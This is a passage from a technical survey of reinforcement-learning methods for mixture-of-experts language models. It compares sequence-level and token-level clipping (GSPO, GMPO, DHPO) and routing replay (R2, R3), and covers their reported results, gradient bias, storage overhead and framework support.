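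This result is unsurprising because the weights are so close to 1. A correct response that stays in the batch has a weight of at most 1.0008, and a wrong one at least 0.9994. Neither is limited in the other direction, but a geometric mean over thousands of tokens rarely moves far from 1. Even the ratio of 1.011 in the worked example changes the gradient by only about 1%, much less than the noise from sampling a different set of responses. Yao and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that GSPO works mainly by giving all tokens nearly equal weight and discarding responses that have drifted too far.

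The same pattern appeared with GRPO on small dense models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on grade-school math problems, removing the token weights made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but training collapsed without clipping. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without harming stability, except when the model trained only on data from the initial policy.

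Yao and colleagues ran this comparison only on dense models, where expert routes can't distort the ratios, so it is unclear whether token weights are equally dispensable in GRPO on an MoE model. A run on Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept GRPO's token-level clipping but gave every unclipped token a weight of 1 would help identify the cause of the collapse. If it stayed stable where ordinary GRPO collapsed, the large multipliers on tokens in wrong responses would be the likely cause. If it also collapsed, the distorted weights would not be necessary for the failure, and the clipping decisions and the mismatch between engines would be the next causes to investigate.

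### Choosing the clipping range

If clipping accounts for most of GSPO's effect, the clipping range is its most important setting. Zheng and colleagues warn that the ranges for token ratios and sequence ratios usually differ by orders of magnitude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows how to turn on sequence ratios with a single option in TRL, a widely used training library, but its example sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, a typical value for token ratios. A run with this setting would have almost no clipping. For the sequence ratio of a 1,000-token response to reach the upper bound of 1.2, about 166 tokens would need a ratio of 3 if the others stayed at 1.

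The published values for sequence ratios also differ widely. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts the upper bound to each prompt, reports that tuning a fixed upper $\varepsilon$ for its own set-up gave 0.005, more than twelve times the value in the GSPO paper. The following table shows what the different choices mean for a correct response of 1,000 tokens in which most ratios are 1:

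| Upper $\varepsilon$ | Source | Tokens with a ratio of 3 needed to drop the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | Zheng and colleagues | 1 |
| 0.0008 | Yao and colleagues | 1 |
| 0.005 | *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* | 5 |
| 0.2 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 166 |

The appropriate clipping range depends on response length, learning rate and the number of updates per batch, because these affect how far the average log ratio moves. A practical starting point is to record the sequence ratios in the last mini-batch of each step, separately for correct and wrong responses, and check how many the chosen bounds would clip. If almost none would be clipped, this suggests the range is too wide to have any effect. If most wrong responses fall outside the range but few correct ones do, the downward shift from routing noise may be the cause.

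### Clipping tokens inside the geometric mean

Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO), the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, gives all unclipped tokens the same weight, as GSPO does, but clips individual tokens. It replaces GRPO's arithmetic mean over tokens with a geometric mean:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GMPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\big|\min(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{r}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i)\big|\right)^{1/T_i}\text{sgn}(\hat{A}_i)\right]$$

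The absolute value lets the formula take a root when the advantage is negative, and the sign function restores the direction of the update. Without clipping, the expression for each response reduces to $s_i\hat{A}_i$, the same as GSPO's, so the two methods differ only in their clipping.

GMPO clips each token's ratio to between $e^{-0.4}$ and $e^{0.4}$, or about 0.67 to 1.49. A clipped token loses its gradient, but its clipped ratio still counts in the average that weights the other tokens. In the worked example, if the response is correct, the ten tokens with a ratio of 3 count as 1.49 each. This makes the geometric mean 1.004, and the other 990 tokens stay in the batch with that weight, whereas GSPO would drop them. If the response is wrong, clipping doesn't apply to high ratios, so all 1,000 tokens have a weight of 1.011, the same as under GSPO.

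Zhang and colleagues prefer GMPO's approach, arguing that extreme token ratios can still dominate the sequence likelihood in GSPO. In the example, the extreme tokens barely change the weights but can determine whether the whole response stays in the batch.

Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of clipping on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a dense model, with eight updates per batch. Averaged over five math benchmarks, GRPO scored 51.2%, while GMPO scored 52.7% with token-level clipping, 52.6% with sequence-level clipping and 52.3% with no clipping. The sequence-level version limited the product of the token ratios to $e^{0.4}$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the 1,000th root of that limit is 1.0004, which is almost the same as GSPO's upper bound. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to favor one kind of clipping. Zhao and colleagues chose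 token-level clipping mainly because it kept the token ratios in a narrower range during training.

The strong results that Zhao and colleagues got without clipping seem to conflict with the collapse that Yao and colleagues observed. Staleness may explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues used data that were at most 7 updates old, while the data in one of Yao and colleagues' settings were between 8 and 23 updates old.

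Zhao and colleagues also report a result for Qwen3-32B, which they list as an MoE model. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, it scored 96.7% when trained with GMPO and 94.6% with GRPO. With one answer per problem, the difference is about ten problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is dense, so either the MoE label or the model name is probably wrong.

### Mixing token and sequence ratios

Better evidence on GMPO and MoE models comes from Min and colleagues, who compared it with GRPO, GSPO and their own method, Dynamic Hybrid Policy Optimization (DHPO), on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. DHPO gives each token a mixture of its own ratio and the sequence ratio:

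$$m_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t} + (1-w_{i,t})\,s_i$$

In one version of DHPO, $w_{i,t}$ is always 0.5. In the other, it grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so a token's own ratio gets more weight when the model is less certain. DHPO clips the two ratios separately before mixing them.

DHPO uses the bounds 0.8 and 1.28 for both the token ratio and the sequence ratio. For the sequence ratio, this range is hundreds of times wider than GSPO's. Sequence ratios will almost never reach these bounds, so DHPO does little filtering of whole responses in practice, and the second term in the mixture is close to a constant weight of $1-w_{i,t}$. This softens both the large multipliers and the clipping. With equal mixing, a token ratio of 3 in a wrong response becomes a weight of about 2. In a correct response, clipping removes only the token-level half of the mixture, so the token keeps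 about half of its normal gradient, while GRPO would drop it completely.

All methods trained on the same 8,192 problems, with 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens for each prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average taken over seven math benchmarks:

| Method | AIME 2024, MoE | AIME 2025, MoE | Average, MoE | Average, dense Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.5 | 14.6 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
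| GSPO | 25.3 | 15.4 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| GMPO | 30.3 | 21.5 | 58.7 | 53.7 |
| DHPO, equal mixing | 32.4 | 24.1 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| DHPO, mixing by uncertainty | 34.4 | 26.5 | 59.7 | 54.3 |

GSPO's lead over GRPO is about the same on the MoE model (0.6 points) as on the dense one (0.5 points). If its main benefit were tolerance of route changes, the lead should be larger on the MoE model. GRPO also completed training without a reported collapse, although Min and colleagues don't mention using replay. The models' responses were short for reasoning models, which gives ratio errors less room to accumulate, so the comparison may not include the conditions in which GRPO fails.

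GMPO and DHPO clearly outperformed GSPO on the MoE model. Both keep most of a response when a few tokens have extreme ratios, which fits the objection that GSPO discards too much. But Min and colleagues used GSPO's original clipping range without tuning it for their set-up, and a wider range might have narrowed the gap.

The version of DHPO that mixes by uncertainty is a useful test of the routing explanation, because it relies most on token ratios where route changes distort them most. It still scored slightly higher than equal mixing on the MoE model, but lower on the dense 4-billion-parameter model. Without route measurements or repeated runs, such small differences can't show how much routing noise affected the results. Tests of other intermediate units provide even less evidence about routing. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) computes one ratio per segment of a response, but its experiments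 trained only a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters.

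## Recording routes and replaying them in training

Routing replay saves the experts that one pass selected for each token and makes later passes use the same ones, which lets GRPO keep its per-token ratios. GSPO instead lets the routes change and makes the objective less sensitive to them.

### Two forms of replay

Recompute replay (R2) is the older published form. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng et al.) describes it as the remedy the Qwen team used before GSPO. At the recompute stage, the training engine chooses routes under the old weights and saves the routes. During the updates that follow, it uses the saved experts instead of running the top-$K$ selection again.

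Ma and colleagues introduced Rollout Routing Replay (R3) in October 2025. The rollout engine records which experts it selects for each token during generation, and the training engine reuses those selections both when it recomputes token probabilities and when it updates the policy.

| Stage | No replay | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Rollout engine's own routes | Rollout engine's own routes | Rollout engine's own routes, saved |
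| Recompute | Training engine's own routes | Training engine's own routes, saved | Routes saved at rollout |
| Update | Routes chosen by the current weights | Routes saved at recompute | Routes saved at rollout |

The effect of each form is visible in the full ratio, the product of the engine term and the staleness term. With R2 it becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}$$

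Both probabilities in the staleness term now use the same experts, so routing drift no longer affects it. The engine term still compares two different routes. With R3, every probability uses the rollout engine's route:

$$\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}$$

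R3 removes both mismatch and drift from the ratio. In the earlier toy layer, suppose the rollout engine selects experts A and B, while the training engine selects A and C under the old weights and A and B under the updated weights. Without replay, the GRPO ratio is 1.42. R2 keeps A and C during the update, which brings the GRPO ratio back to about 1 but leaves the engine term at 0.70. R3 uses the rollout engine's selection, A and B, throughout, so both terms are close to 1.

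R2 has no effect when there is only one update per batch. The training engine still has the old weights when it computes the gradient, so it would select the same experts that R2 saved. Replaying them leaves the probabilities and the gradient unchanged, apart from any noise between repeated passes. With eight mini-batches, R2 starts to have an effect at the second. R3 takes its routes from a different engine, so it changes the computation from the first mini-batch.

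Both forms train the model with routes it might not choose itself, and Jin and colleagues show that this biases the gradient in R3.

### Saved experts, current gate weights

R3 saves a mask that marks which experts the rollout engine selected, but not their gating weights. Ma and colleagues compute those from the training engine's current router logits $s_i$, with the usual softmax restricted to the saved set of experts $E$:

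$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in E} e^{s_j}} \quad (i \in E)$$

The layer's output $\mathbf{y}$ is then the weighted sum of these experts' outputs, as it is without replay.

The weights come from the current logits so that the router can keep learning. If the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ stays fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to the logit of a saved expert is

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,\big(\mathcal{E}_i(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{y}\big)$$

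The gating weight is zero for every expert outside the recorded route. If the system replayed the old gating weights as well as the route, they would be constants, and no gradient would reach the router through this layer's output.

In the toy layer, suppose the saved experts are A and B, but the training engine's logits are 2.00 for A, 0.999 for B and 1.001 for C. Native routing would select A and C and give the sampled token a probability of 0.55. With replay, A and B have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the probability stays at 0.78. The derivatives are −0.20 for A's logit and +0.20 for B's. An update that makes the token more likely therefore shifts weight from A to B, while C's logit gets no gradient from this token.

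R3 replaces only the mask, so it also works with other gating functions, such as the sigmoid in Moonlight-16B-A3B. But it doesn't reproduce the whole rollout computation. *Stale but Stable* points out that the hidden states, router logits, expert weights and later layers may still differ between the two engines.

On identical weights, Ma and colleagues found that R3 roughly halved the training–inference KL of Qwen3-30B-A3B, to $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$. They also compared the model with five sizes of dense Qwen3 model, between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters:

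| Model | KL | $F(2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Qwen3 models | $6.0$ to $10.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $0.4$ to $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base and reasoning versions | $13.4$ and $15.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $29.9$ and $33.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The same two with R3 | $5.3$ and $7.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $0.9$ and $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Replay reduces the mismatch between the MoE model's engines to about the level of a dense model's. Among the dense models, the mismatch shows no clear trend with size, so the MoE model's extra mismatch without replay probably comes from its routes rather than its parameter count.

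This improvement comes from correcting the roughly 10% of routers where the engines select different experts. These differences are rare in the first layer, most common at layer 36 of 48, and less common in the last few layers. They are also concentrated in mathematical text, where the tokens for digits, "frac" and "cdot" average 14 to 17 changed selections. Replay therefore has the most effect on the calculations that determine whether a math answer is correct.

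### Results on mathematics

In their main experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether this closer agreement prevents collapse. They trained on about 100,000 math problems for up to 180 steps and evaluated the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the hardest level of MATH500. To reduce sampling noise, they averaged over 32 answers per problem on the two AIME sets, 16 on AMC and 4 on MATH500. The table gives each run's best average over the four benchmarks. TIS is the main alternative in the single-update runs.

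| Starting model, updates per batch | Method | Best average | At step | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 8 | GRPO | 48.84 | 100 | 120 |
| | GSPO | 66.76 | 125 | None |
| | GRPO + R3 | 68.05 | 180 | None |
| | GSPO + R3 | 69.00 | 165 | None |
| Instruction-tuned, 1 | GRPO | 62.23 | 55 | 60 |
| | GRPO + TIS | 66.24 | 90 | 105 |
| | GRPO + R3 | 71.83 | 165 | None |
| | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 70.14 | 175 | None |
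| Base, 1 | GRPO | 61.69 | 100 | 105 |
| | GRPO + TIS | 69.22 | 170 | None |
| | GRPO + R3 | 70.73 | 180 | None |
| | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 69.17 | 175 | None |
| Tuned on long reasoning, 4 | GSPO | 74.62 | 55 | 90 |
| | GRPO + R3 | 77.00 | 165 | None |
| Tuned on long reasoning, 1 | GRPO | 75.30 | 25 | 40 |
| | GRPO + R3 | 76.79 | 180 | None |

Six of the eight runs without R3 collapsed, and none of the eight with R3 did. The engines also stayed in agreement throughout training in the R3 runs, with $F(2)$ below $10^{-4}$. For the base model, gradient norms were smaller with R3, and responses lengthened rapidly at the start of training. Without R3, response length increased only slowly after step 80 and fluctuated more.

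The evidence on scores is weaker than the evidence on stability. A run's best score is the maximum of up to 36 tests, but the run that collapsed at step 60 had only about 12 tests before it collapsed, so noise alone would favor the longer runs. Every R3 run also reached its best score at step 165 or later, so training beyond the 180-step limit might have produced further gains or a collapse.

The size of R3's gain depends heavily on the comparison. In the runs with eight updates, R3 raised GRPO's best average by 19 points, but GRPO + R3 beat GSPO by only 1.29 points, and adding R3 to GSPO gained 2.24. With one run per method, differences as small as the last two could easily be chance. The reasoning-tuned model gained at most 2.4 points, probably because it was already strong at the start. R3 mainly helped that model by allowing training to continue.

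R3 with TIS scored 1.69 points lower than R3 alone on the instruction-tuned model and 1.56 points lower on the base model. (The paper's text gives the first gap as 3.29 points, which doesn't match its table.) Ma and colleagues suggest that R3 leaves little mismatch for TIS to correct.

### Results on other models and tasks

The pattern also held for a model from another developer. When Ma and colleagues trained their fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GRPO reached a best average of 23.55 before it collapsed at step 100. With R3, the run lasted the full 250 steps and reached 26.43 at step 235.

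They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to repair software by reading files, running commands and editing code over up to 50 turns. Each step used a batch of 64, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model trained with plain GRPO solved 31.8% before training collapsed. With GRPO + R3, it solved 38.6% at step 160, which is 34 more issues than with plain GRPO.

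Independent tests show smaller effects. *Relax* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math with and without R3 in two frameworks, and all four runs followed the same reward curve, so replay neither slowed learning nor improved it. In the asynchronous experiments of *Stale but Stable*, R3 raised GSPO's best AIME 2024 score by about 1.7 points at both lags tested, to 34.00 with a lag of 1 and 33.13 with a lag of 8. GRPO's score rose by 0.6 points at the shorter lag but fell by 0.6 at the longer one. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the GRPO results show no clear change.

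### Routes in multi-turn tasks

In a multi-turn task, the model pauses whenever it calls a tool, then continues from the tool's output. To avoid processing the whole conversation again, the rollout engine keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in its key-value cache. The routers don't run again for these tokens, so they produce no new routes. Ma and colleagues therefore store the routes with the cache, and the engine retrieves both when the same text comes up again. Otherwise, the engine would have to reprocess the conversation at every turn to recover the routes.

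Many engines share a cache between requests that begin with the same text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, describes using a separate cache for each request instead. No part of a response's cache then comes from another request, so the response's routes stay consistent with the computation that produced it.

The saved routes must also match their tokens. Agent software often converts the model's output to text and back to tokens before the next turn, which can split the same text differently. The routes would then belong to tokens that are no longer in the sequence. *T1* (2026), a report on training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to work in a computer terminal, avoids this by passing the original token IDs to the trainer. An audit of 1,402 samples found no altered tokens among those that contribute to the gradient.

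Some positions at the boundary between turns may still lack a route. *T1* gives such a position the route of the one before it, but only if the position lacking a route doesn't affect the loss, which limits the copying to 0.003% of positions. If any other route is missing, the system aborts the rollout. Dropping only the affected samples would bias the batch toward responses whose routes the system captured. With both route replay and the original token numbers, the mean absolute difference in log-probability fell from 0.021 to 0.013. *T1* doesn't separate their effects.

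Replay also affects other parts of the training software. Many trainers save memory by discarding intermediate results and rerunning each layer during the backward pass, so the replay code has to supply the same routes again. *T1* tracks its position in the saved routes separately for the forward and backward passes. It also switches off the penalty for moving away from a reference model, because the reference model chooses its own routes and would differ from the policy even before the first update. It switches off the auxiliary loss that encourages an even load across experts as well, because that loss would push the router away from the choices that replay enforces.

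### Responses that span several policy versions

With partial rollout, when a response is interrupted by an update and then reprocessed, the tokens written before the update get a second set of routes. The model generated those tokens under the old routes, but it generated the later tokens from context computed with the new routes.

To match the rollout exactly, training has to use the right routes for each token and for everything before it, since later tokens depend on the cached results of earlier ones. The tokens in part A need the old routes. The tokens in part B need the new routes on part A as well as on part B. One training pass can't satisfy both requirements. Ma and colleagues compare five ways to handle this:

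| Method | Routes used in training | Correct for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the latest routes | New on A, new on B | Part B | Part A trains under routes that did not generate it |
| Join the two sets | Old on A, new on B | Part A | Part B trains with a different context |
| Train two sequences | Old on A in the first; new on A and B in the second | Both | Part A goes through training twice |
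| Replay old routes when reprocessing A | Old on A, new on B | Both | The rollout engine has to accept routes from outside |
| Keep the old cache and skip reprocessing | Old on A, new on B | Both | Part B relies on outdated results and may be worse |

The first two methods are the easiest to build. Training two sequences requires no change to the rollout engine but takes much more computation when updates are frequent. If one update interrupts a response halfway, training on that response takes about 1.5 times the usual computation. If four updates split it into five equal parts, training takes about 3 times the usual computation, because each part needs its own sequence containing everything before it.

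Keeping the old cache is simple and is the only method that saves computation, but it changes what the model generates. Ma and colleagues analyze the correctness and overhead of these methods but don't compare them in training runs, so it is unclear how much a partly wrong set of routes harms the model.

### Storage and speed

In the throughput test by Ma and colleagues, a step without replay covered 20.4 million tokens on average. With one byte per expert number, the routes for one step take up

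$$20.4 \times 10^6 \times 48 \times 8 \approx 7.8 \text{ GB}$$

One byte can distinguish 256 experts, which is enough for this model's 128 and for the 256 in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A model with 384 experts per layer, such as the largest MiMo-V2.6, needs two bytes. Current software generally uses larger numbers than necessary:

| Size of each expert number | Per token | Per step of 20.4 million tokens | Used by |
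|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 384 bytes | 7.8 GB | |
| 2 bytes | 768 bytes | 15.7 GB | vLLM; Ma and colleagues |
| 4 bytes | 1,536 bytes | 31.3 GB | SGLang, as used in Miles |

The routes rarely need to be in GPU memory. Ma and colleagues keep them in CPU memory until the trainer processes the corresponding response. They calculate that routes stored as two-byte numbers take up a maximum of 48 GB per step, or 1.5 GB per machine on 32 machines, if all 2,048 responses reach 32,768 tokens. During generation, the routes stored with the key-value cache add about 2.5 GB of CPU memory per eight-GPU machine, 1/128 of the cache's size.

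In the same test, ten steps took 4,820 seconds without R3 and 4,967 seconds with it. The R3 run also processed slightly fewer tokens, so the time per token rose by 3.45%. For the same model, *Relax* reports that R3 lengthened a step by 32% in veRL, the framework that Ma and colleagues also used, but by only 1.9% in its own system.

The difference in overhead probably comes from how the routes are transferred between processes. Even 31 GB over an eight-minute step averages only about 65 MB per second, which is little for a training cluster. *Relax* attributes its lower overhead to avoiding a slow Python conversion and repeated copies between GPU and CPU memory. A team that sees a large slowdown should examine this transfer before giving up on replay.

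### Software support

To support R3, a framework needs a rollout engine that returns its routes and a trainer that accepts them. The two main open-source rollout engines, vLLM and SGLang, can both return routes. vLLM's *routed experts replay* describes a server option that adds them to each response. The server returns a prompt's routes once for all its answers, which saves space when GRPO samples eight answers. *Miles v0.1* uses the corresponding feature in SGLang.

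Switching engines requires checking how positions are numbered. vLLM's documentation describes one row of routes for every prompt token and every generated token, while *Miles v0.1* describes one row fewer than the number of tokens. A trainer written for the wrong convention could shift the routes by one position.

Training libraries support router replay, usually as an option. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* documents it for NeMo RL, the company's reinforcement-learning library, and Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)* documents both forms for a training toolkit.

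| Framework | Replay offered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | R3 | Off by default; tested only with Megatron for training and vLLM for rollout |
| Swift | R2 and R3 | Off by default; requires Megatron, and R3 also requires vLLM 0.14.0 or later |
| Miles | R3 | Each training recipe turns it on or off; uses SGLang |
| veRL and Relax | R3 | *Relax* tested both with Qwen3-30B-A3B |

### Use in released models

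DeepSeek used this kind of replay before R2 or R3 was published. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls the method Keep Routing and says the company has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. As in R3, the training software enforces the routes from the inference framework. The report describes this as crucial for stable reinforcement learning with MoE models. DeepSeek also replays the set of candidate tokens that remained after top-$p$ or top-$k$ sampling, as Xiaomi does for MiMo-V2.6.

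Xiaomi used R3 for MiMo-V2-Flash, with 8-bit numbers in both engines, and continued to replay routes for MiMo-V2.6. Several of R3's inventors work at Xiaomi, so Xiaomi's adoption is less independent than DeepSeek's. *T1*, from September 2026, is another example, on a model about four times the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Not all large recent runs use replay. *Miles v0.1* describes asynchronous training of GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, without R3. It explains that asynchronous training has many other sources of mismatch, so replay may have only a limited effect. Some of the framework's other MoE recipes enable R3.

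### Balancing the load with saved routes

Saved routes can also speed up training. Large MoE models spread their experts over many GPUs, and a GPU that holds busy experts makes the others wait. During reinforcement learning, the busiest experts change quickly. *ReLibra* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that usually fewer than half of the busiest experts in one micro-batch (the portion of a batch that the trainer processes at once) remained among the busiest in the next. In one layer of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the uneven load lengthened the forward pass by 40%.

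Most load-balancing systems predict demand from recent batches, which works poorly when demand shifts quickly. With replay, the trainer has every token's expert assignments before it starts. *ReLibra* uses them to rearrange experts across machines before each batch, which evens out the total load. For each micro-batch, it then copies the busiest experts to other GPUs within the same machine, where connections are faster. It plans both steps while the system computes rewards, so the planning doesn't delay training.

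*ReLibra* reports up to 1.6 times the training throughput of Megatron-LM and up to 1.2 times that of EPLB, a load balancer that copies busy experts, even when EPLB was given the true loads in advance. These figures cover only the training stage, so the gain for a whole step is smaller when generation takes most of the time. *RoutePack* (2026) uses the saved routes to place experts on GPUs and also to choose which responses to process together. Where uneven load is a serious bottleneck, these savings could exceed the overhead of recording the routes.

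## Deciding when replay helps and which routes to replay

A deployed model has no recorded routes and selects its own experts for every token. Routing replay therefore optimises a slightly different policy from the deployed one, and it helps only if the benefit of steadier probability ratios outweighs this bias.

### The policy that replay trains

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues compare both forms of replay with native routing, in which the current weights choose the experts in the training engine:

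| Form | First mini-batch | Later mini-batches |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | Same routes as native routing | Training engine's routes under the old weights |
| R3 | Rollout engine's routes under the old weights | Rollout engine's routes under the old weights |

Under R2, one update per batch is free of bias, which is half of them when there are two but only an eighth when there are eight. R3 can alter the routes in every mini-batch. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that the better choice between R2 and R3 would depend on the number of updates per batch.

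Native routing in the training engine is also an imperfect standard, because a deployed model usually runs in an inference engine, often the same program that generated the rollouts. Before the first update, R3 replays the routes that the inference engine chose with the current weights, so these routes may match the deployed model's routes better than the training engine's own choices do. This advantage fades as updates change the weights.

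Benchmark scores already include the cost of the bias. In a test the model writes new answers, so there is nothing to replay.

### Gradients that replay removes

Jin and colleagues derive the bias for one token in one layer. Let $S$ be the set of experts in use, $\mathbf{x}$ the layer's input, $\mathbf{y}$ its output and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Expert $j$ has weights $\psi_j$, and $\mathbf{J}_j$ is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to them. The direct gradient for the expert's weights is

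$$\nabla_{\psi_j}\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\mathbf{J}_j^\top\boldsymbol{\delta} & j \in S \\ 0 & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

and the gradient for its router logit is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\big(\mathcal{E}_j(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{y}\big) & j \in S \\ 0 & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

Their first proposition concerns an expert that the current router would select for a token but that is missing from the record. Under replay, the token gives that expert's weights and logit no direct gradient. Under native routing, both gradients would be nonzero unless the expressions above cancelled. Conversely, an expert that appears only in the record receives a gradient that native routing would not give it. Experts that are both in the record and selected by the current router can also receive different gradients, because the gating weights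 and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ change.

In the earlier toy layer, suppose the recorded route uses experts A and B, but the current router would choose A and C. Expert C outputs −2, which makes the sampled token less likely. If the token belongs to a correct response, native routing would lower C's logit, raise A's, and train C to give a higher output. Replay leaves C unchanged and shifts weight from A to B, so A's logit falls instead, with a gradient about six times smaller. The deployed model may still select C for a similar token, even though C's output hasn't improved.

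In the second proposition, the bias is the gradient of the objective with recorded routes minus its gradient with native routes. According to the proposition, this difference is nonzero for some combination of routes, expert weights and policy-gradient loss.

These results show that a bias can exist, but not how large it is. The derivation holds the layer's input fixed, so it leaves out effects that pass through other layers. An expert that loses one token's gradient may also still learn from other tokens. Finally, the derivation uses the same old log-probabilities for both objectives, whereas R3 recomputes them with the recorded routes, so the analysis leaves out the main benefit of replay, which is a steadier ratio.

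The native token-level objective only approximates the expected reward, and the approximation gets worse when route changes push the ratios away from 1. A gradient that is biased relative to native routing is therefore not necessarily biased relative to the gradient of the expected reward, and reducing the first bias may not reduce the second.

In *Predictive Routing Replay for MoE-based LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with R2 and two updates per batch, then compared the replayed experts with those the current router preferred. All eight agreed in 88.8% of routers, one differed in 11.0%, and two or more differed in the remaining 0.2%. About 1.4% of expert selections therefore sent their direct gradient to an expert the current router would not have chosen. The difference would probably be larger without any replay, because replay in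 earlier layers keeps the inputs to later routers similar.

Without replay, the routes differed in 23.1% of routers, which amounts to at least 3.3% of expert selections. Both figures differ from the 10% drift after an update that Zheng and colleagues reported in their GSPO paper, so the amount of drift evidently depends on the training set-up.

In some methods, the developer wants the gradients that Jin and colleagues call biased. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends tokens through alternative experts during rollout to generate solutions by other computational paths. If training then used native routing, the explored experts might receive no gradient from the responses they helped produce. The method uses R3 to make sure these experts receive that gradient.

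### The MiniRL experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested their conjecture in December 2025, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They used a simple objective called MiniRL, which stays close to the first-order approximation of the expected reward:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{MiniRL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t\,\text{sg}[w_t]\,\hat{A}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

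Here $w_t$ is the full token ratio, the product of the engine term and the staleness term, and sg marks it as a constant when computing the gradient. The mask $M_t$ applies GRPO's clipping rule to the staleness term alone, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.27. It is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise.

Unlike GRPO, MiniRL corrects for the gap between the engines and doesn't divide by the length of the response. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The experiments also used truncated importance sampling to cap $w_t$ at 5, so a token with a ratio of 17 in a wrong response would be weighted by 5 instead of 17.

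Zheng and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and trained it on 4,096 math problems. They ran rollouts in FP8, an 8-bit format, and training in bf16. They chose this mismatch as a stress test, because the lower precision widens the gap between the rollout and training engines. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, with 16 responses for each of 64 prompts. To vary staleness, they sampled enough responses for one, two, four or eight updates at a time. They measured accuracy on 90 problems from the math competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 32 answers per problem.

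With one update per batch, plain MiniRL was the most stable method and scored highest. R2 has no effect in this setting. R3 reduced the training–inference KL but didn't improve the scores. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, and adding R3 to that version lowered them further.

Removing the engine correction made training collapse quickly, with a sharp drop in entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). Adding R3 didn't prevent this. Replay makes both engines use the same experts, but an 8-bit rollout still computes those experts' outputs less precisely, and the remaining difference between the engines was evidently large enough to make training collapse.

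With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if it lacked either replay or clipping. Even with fixed routes, the weights can move too far without clipping.

R2 outperformed R3 with two updates, but R3 did better with four and eight. At these higher levels of staleness, R2 eventually became unstable, and its best score before the collapse was slightly lower than R3's.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3's altered routes do more harm than good when staleness is low, and that the steadier ratios matter more when staleness is high. R2's shrinking share of unbiased updates fits this explanation. But the experiments varied only the overall method and the number of updates, so they can't show how much of the result comes from bias.

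Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores, so replay mattered mainly because it let training use stale data without collapsing. R2 was also enough in a test on a small experimental Qwen3Next model, with two updates per batch and responses of up to 65,536 tokens. Three versions of the model, each fine-tuned on data from a different AI system, reached comparable final scores.

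### The disagreement over single updates

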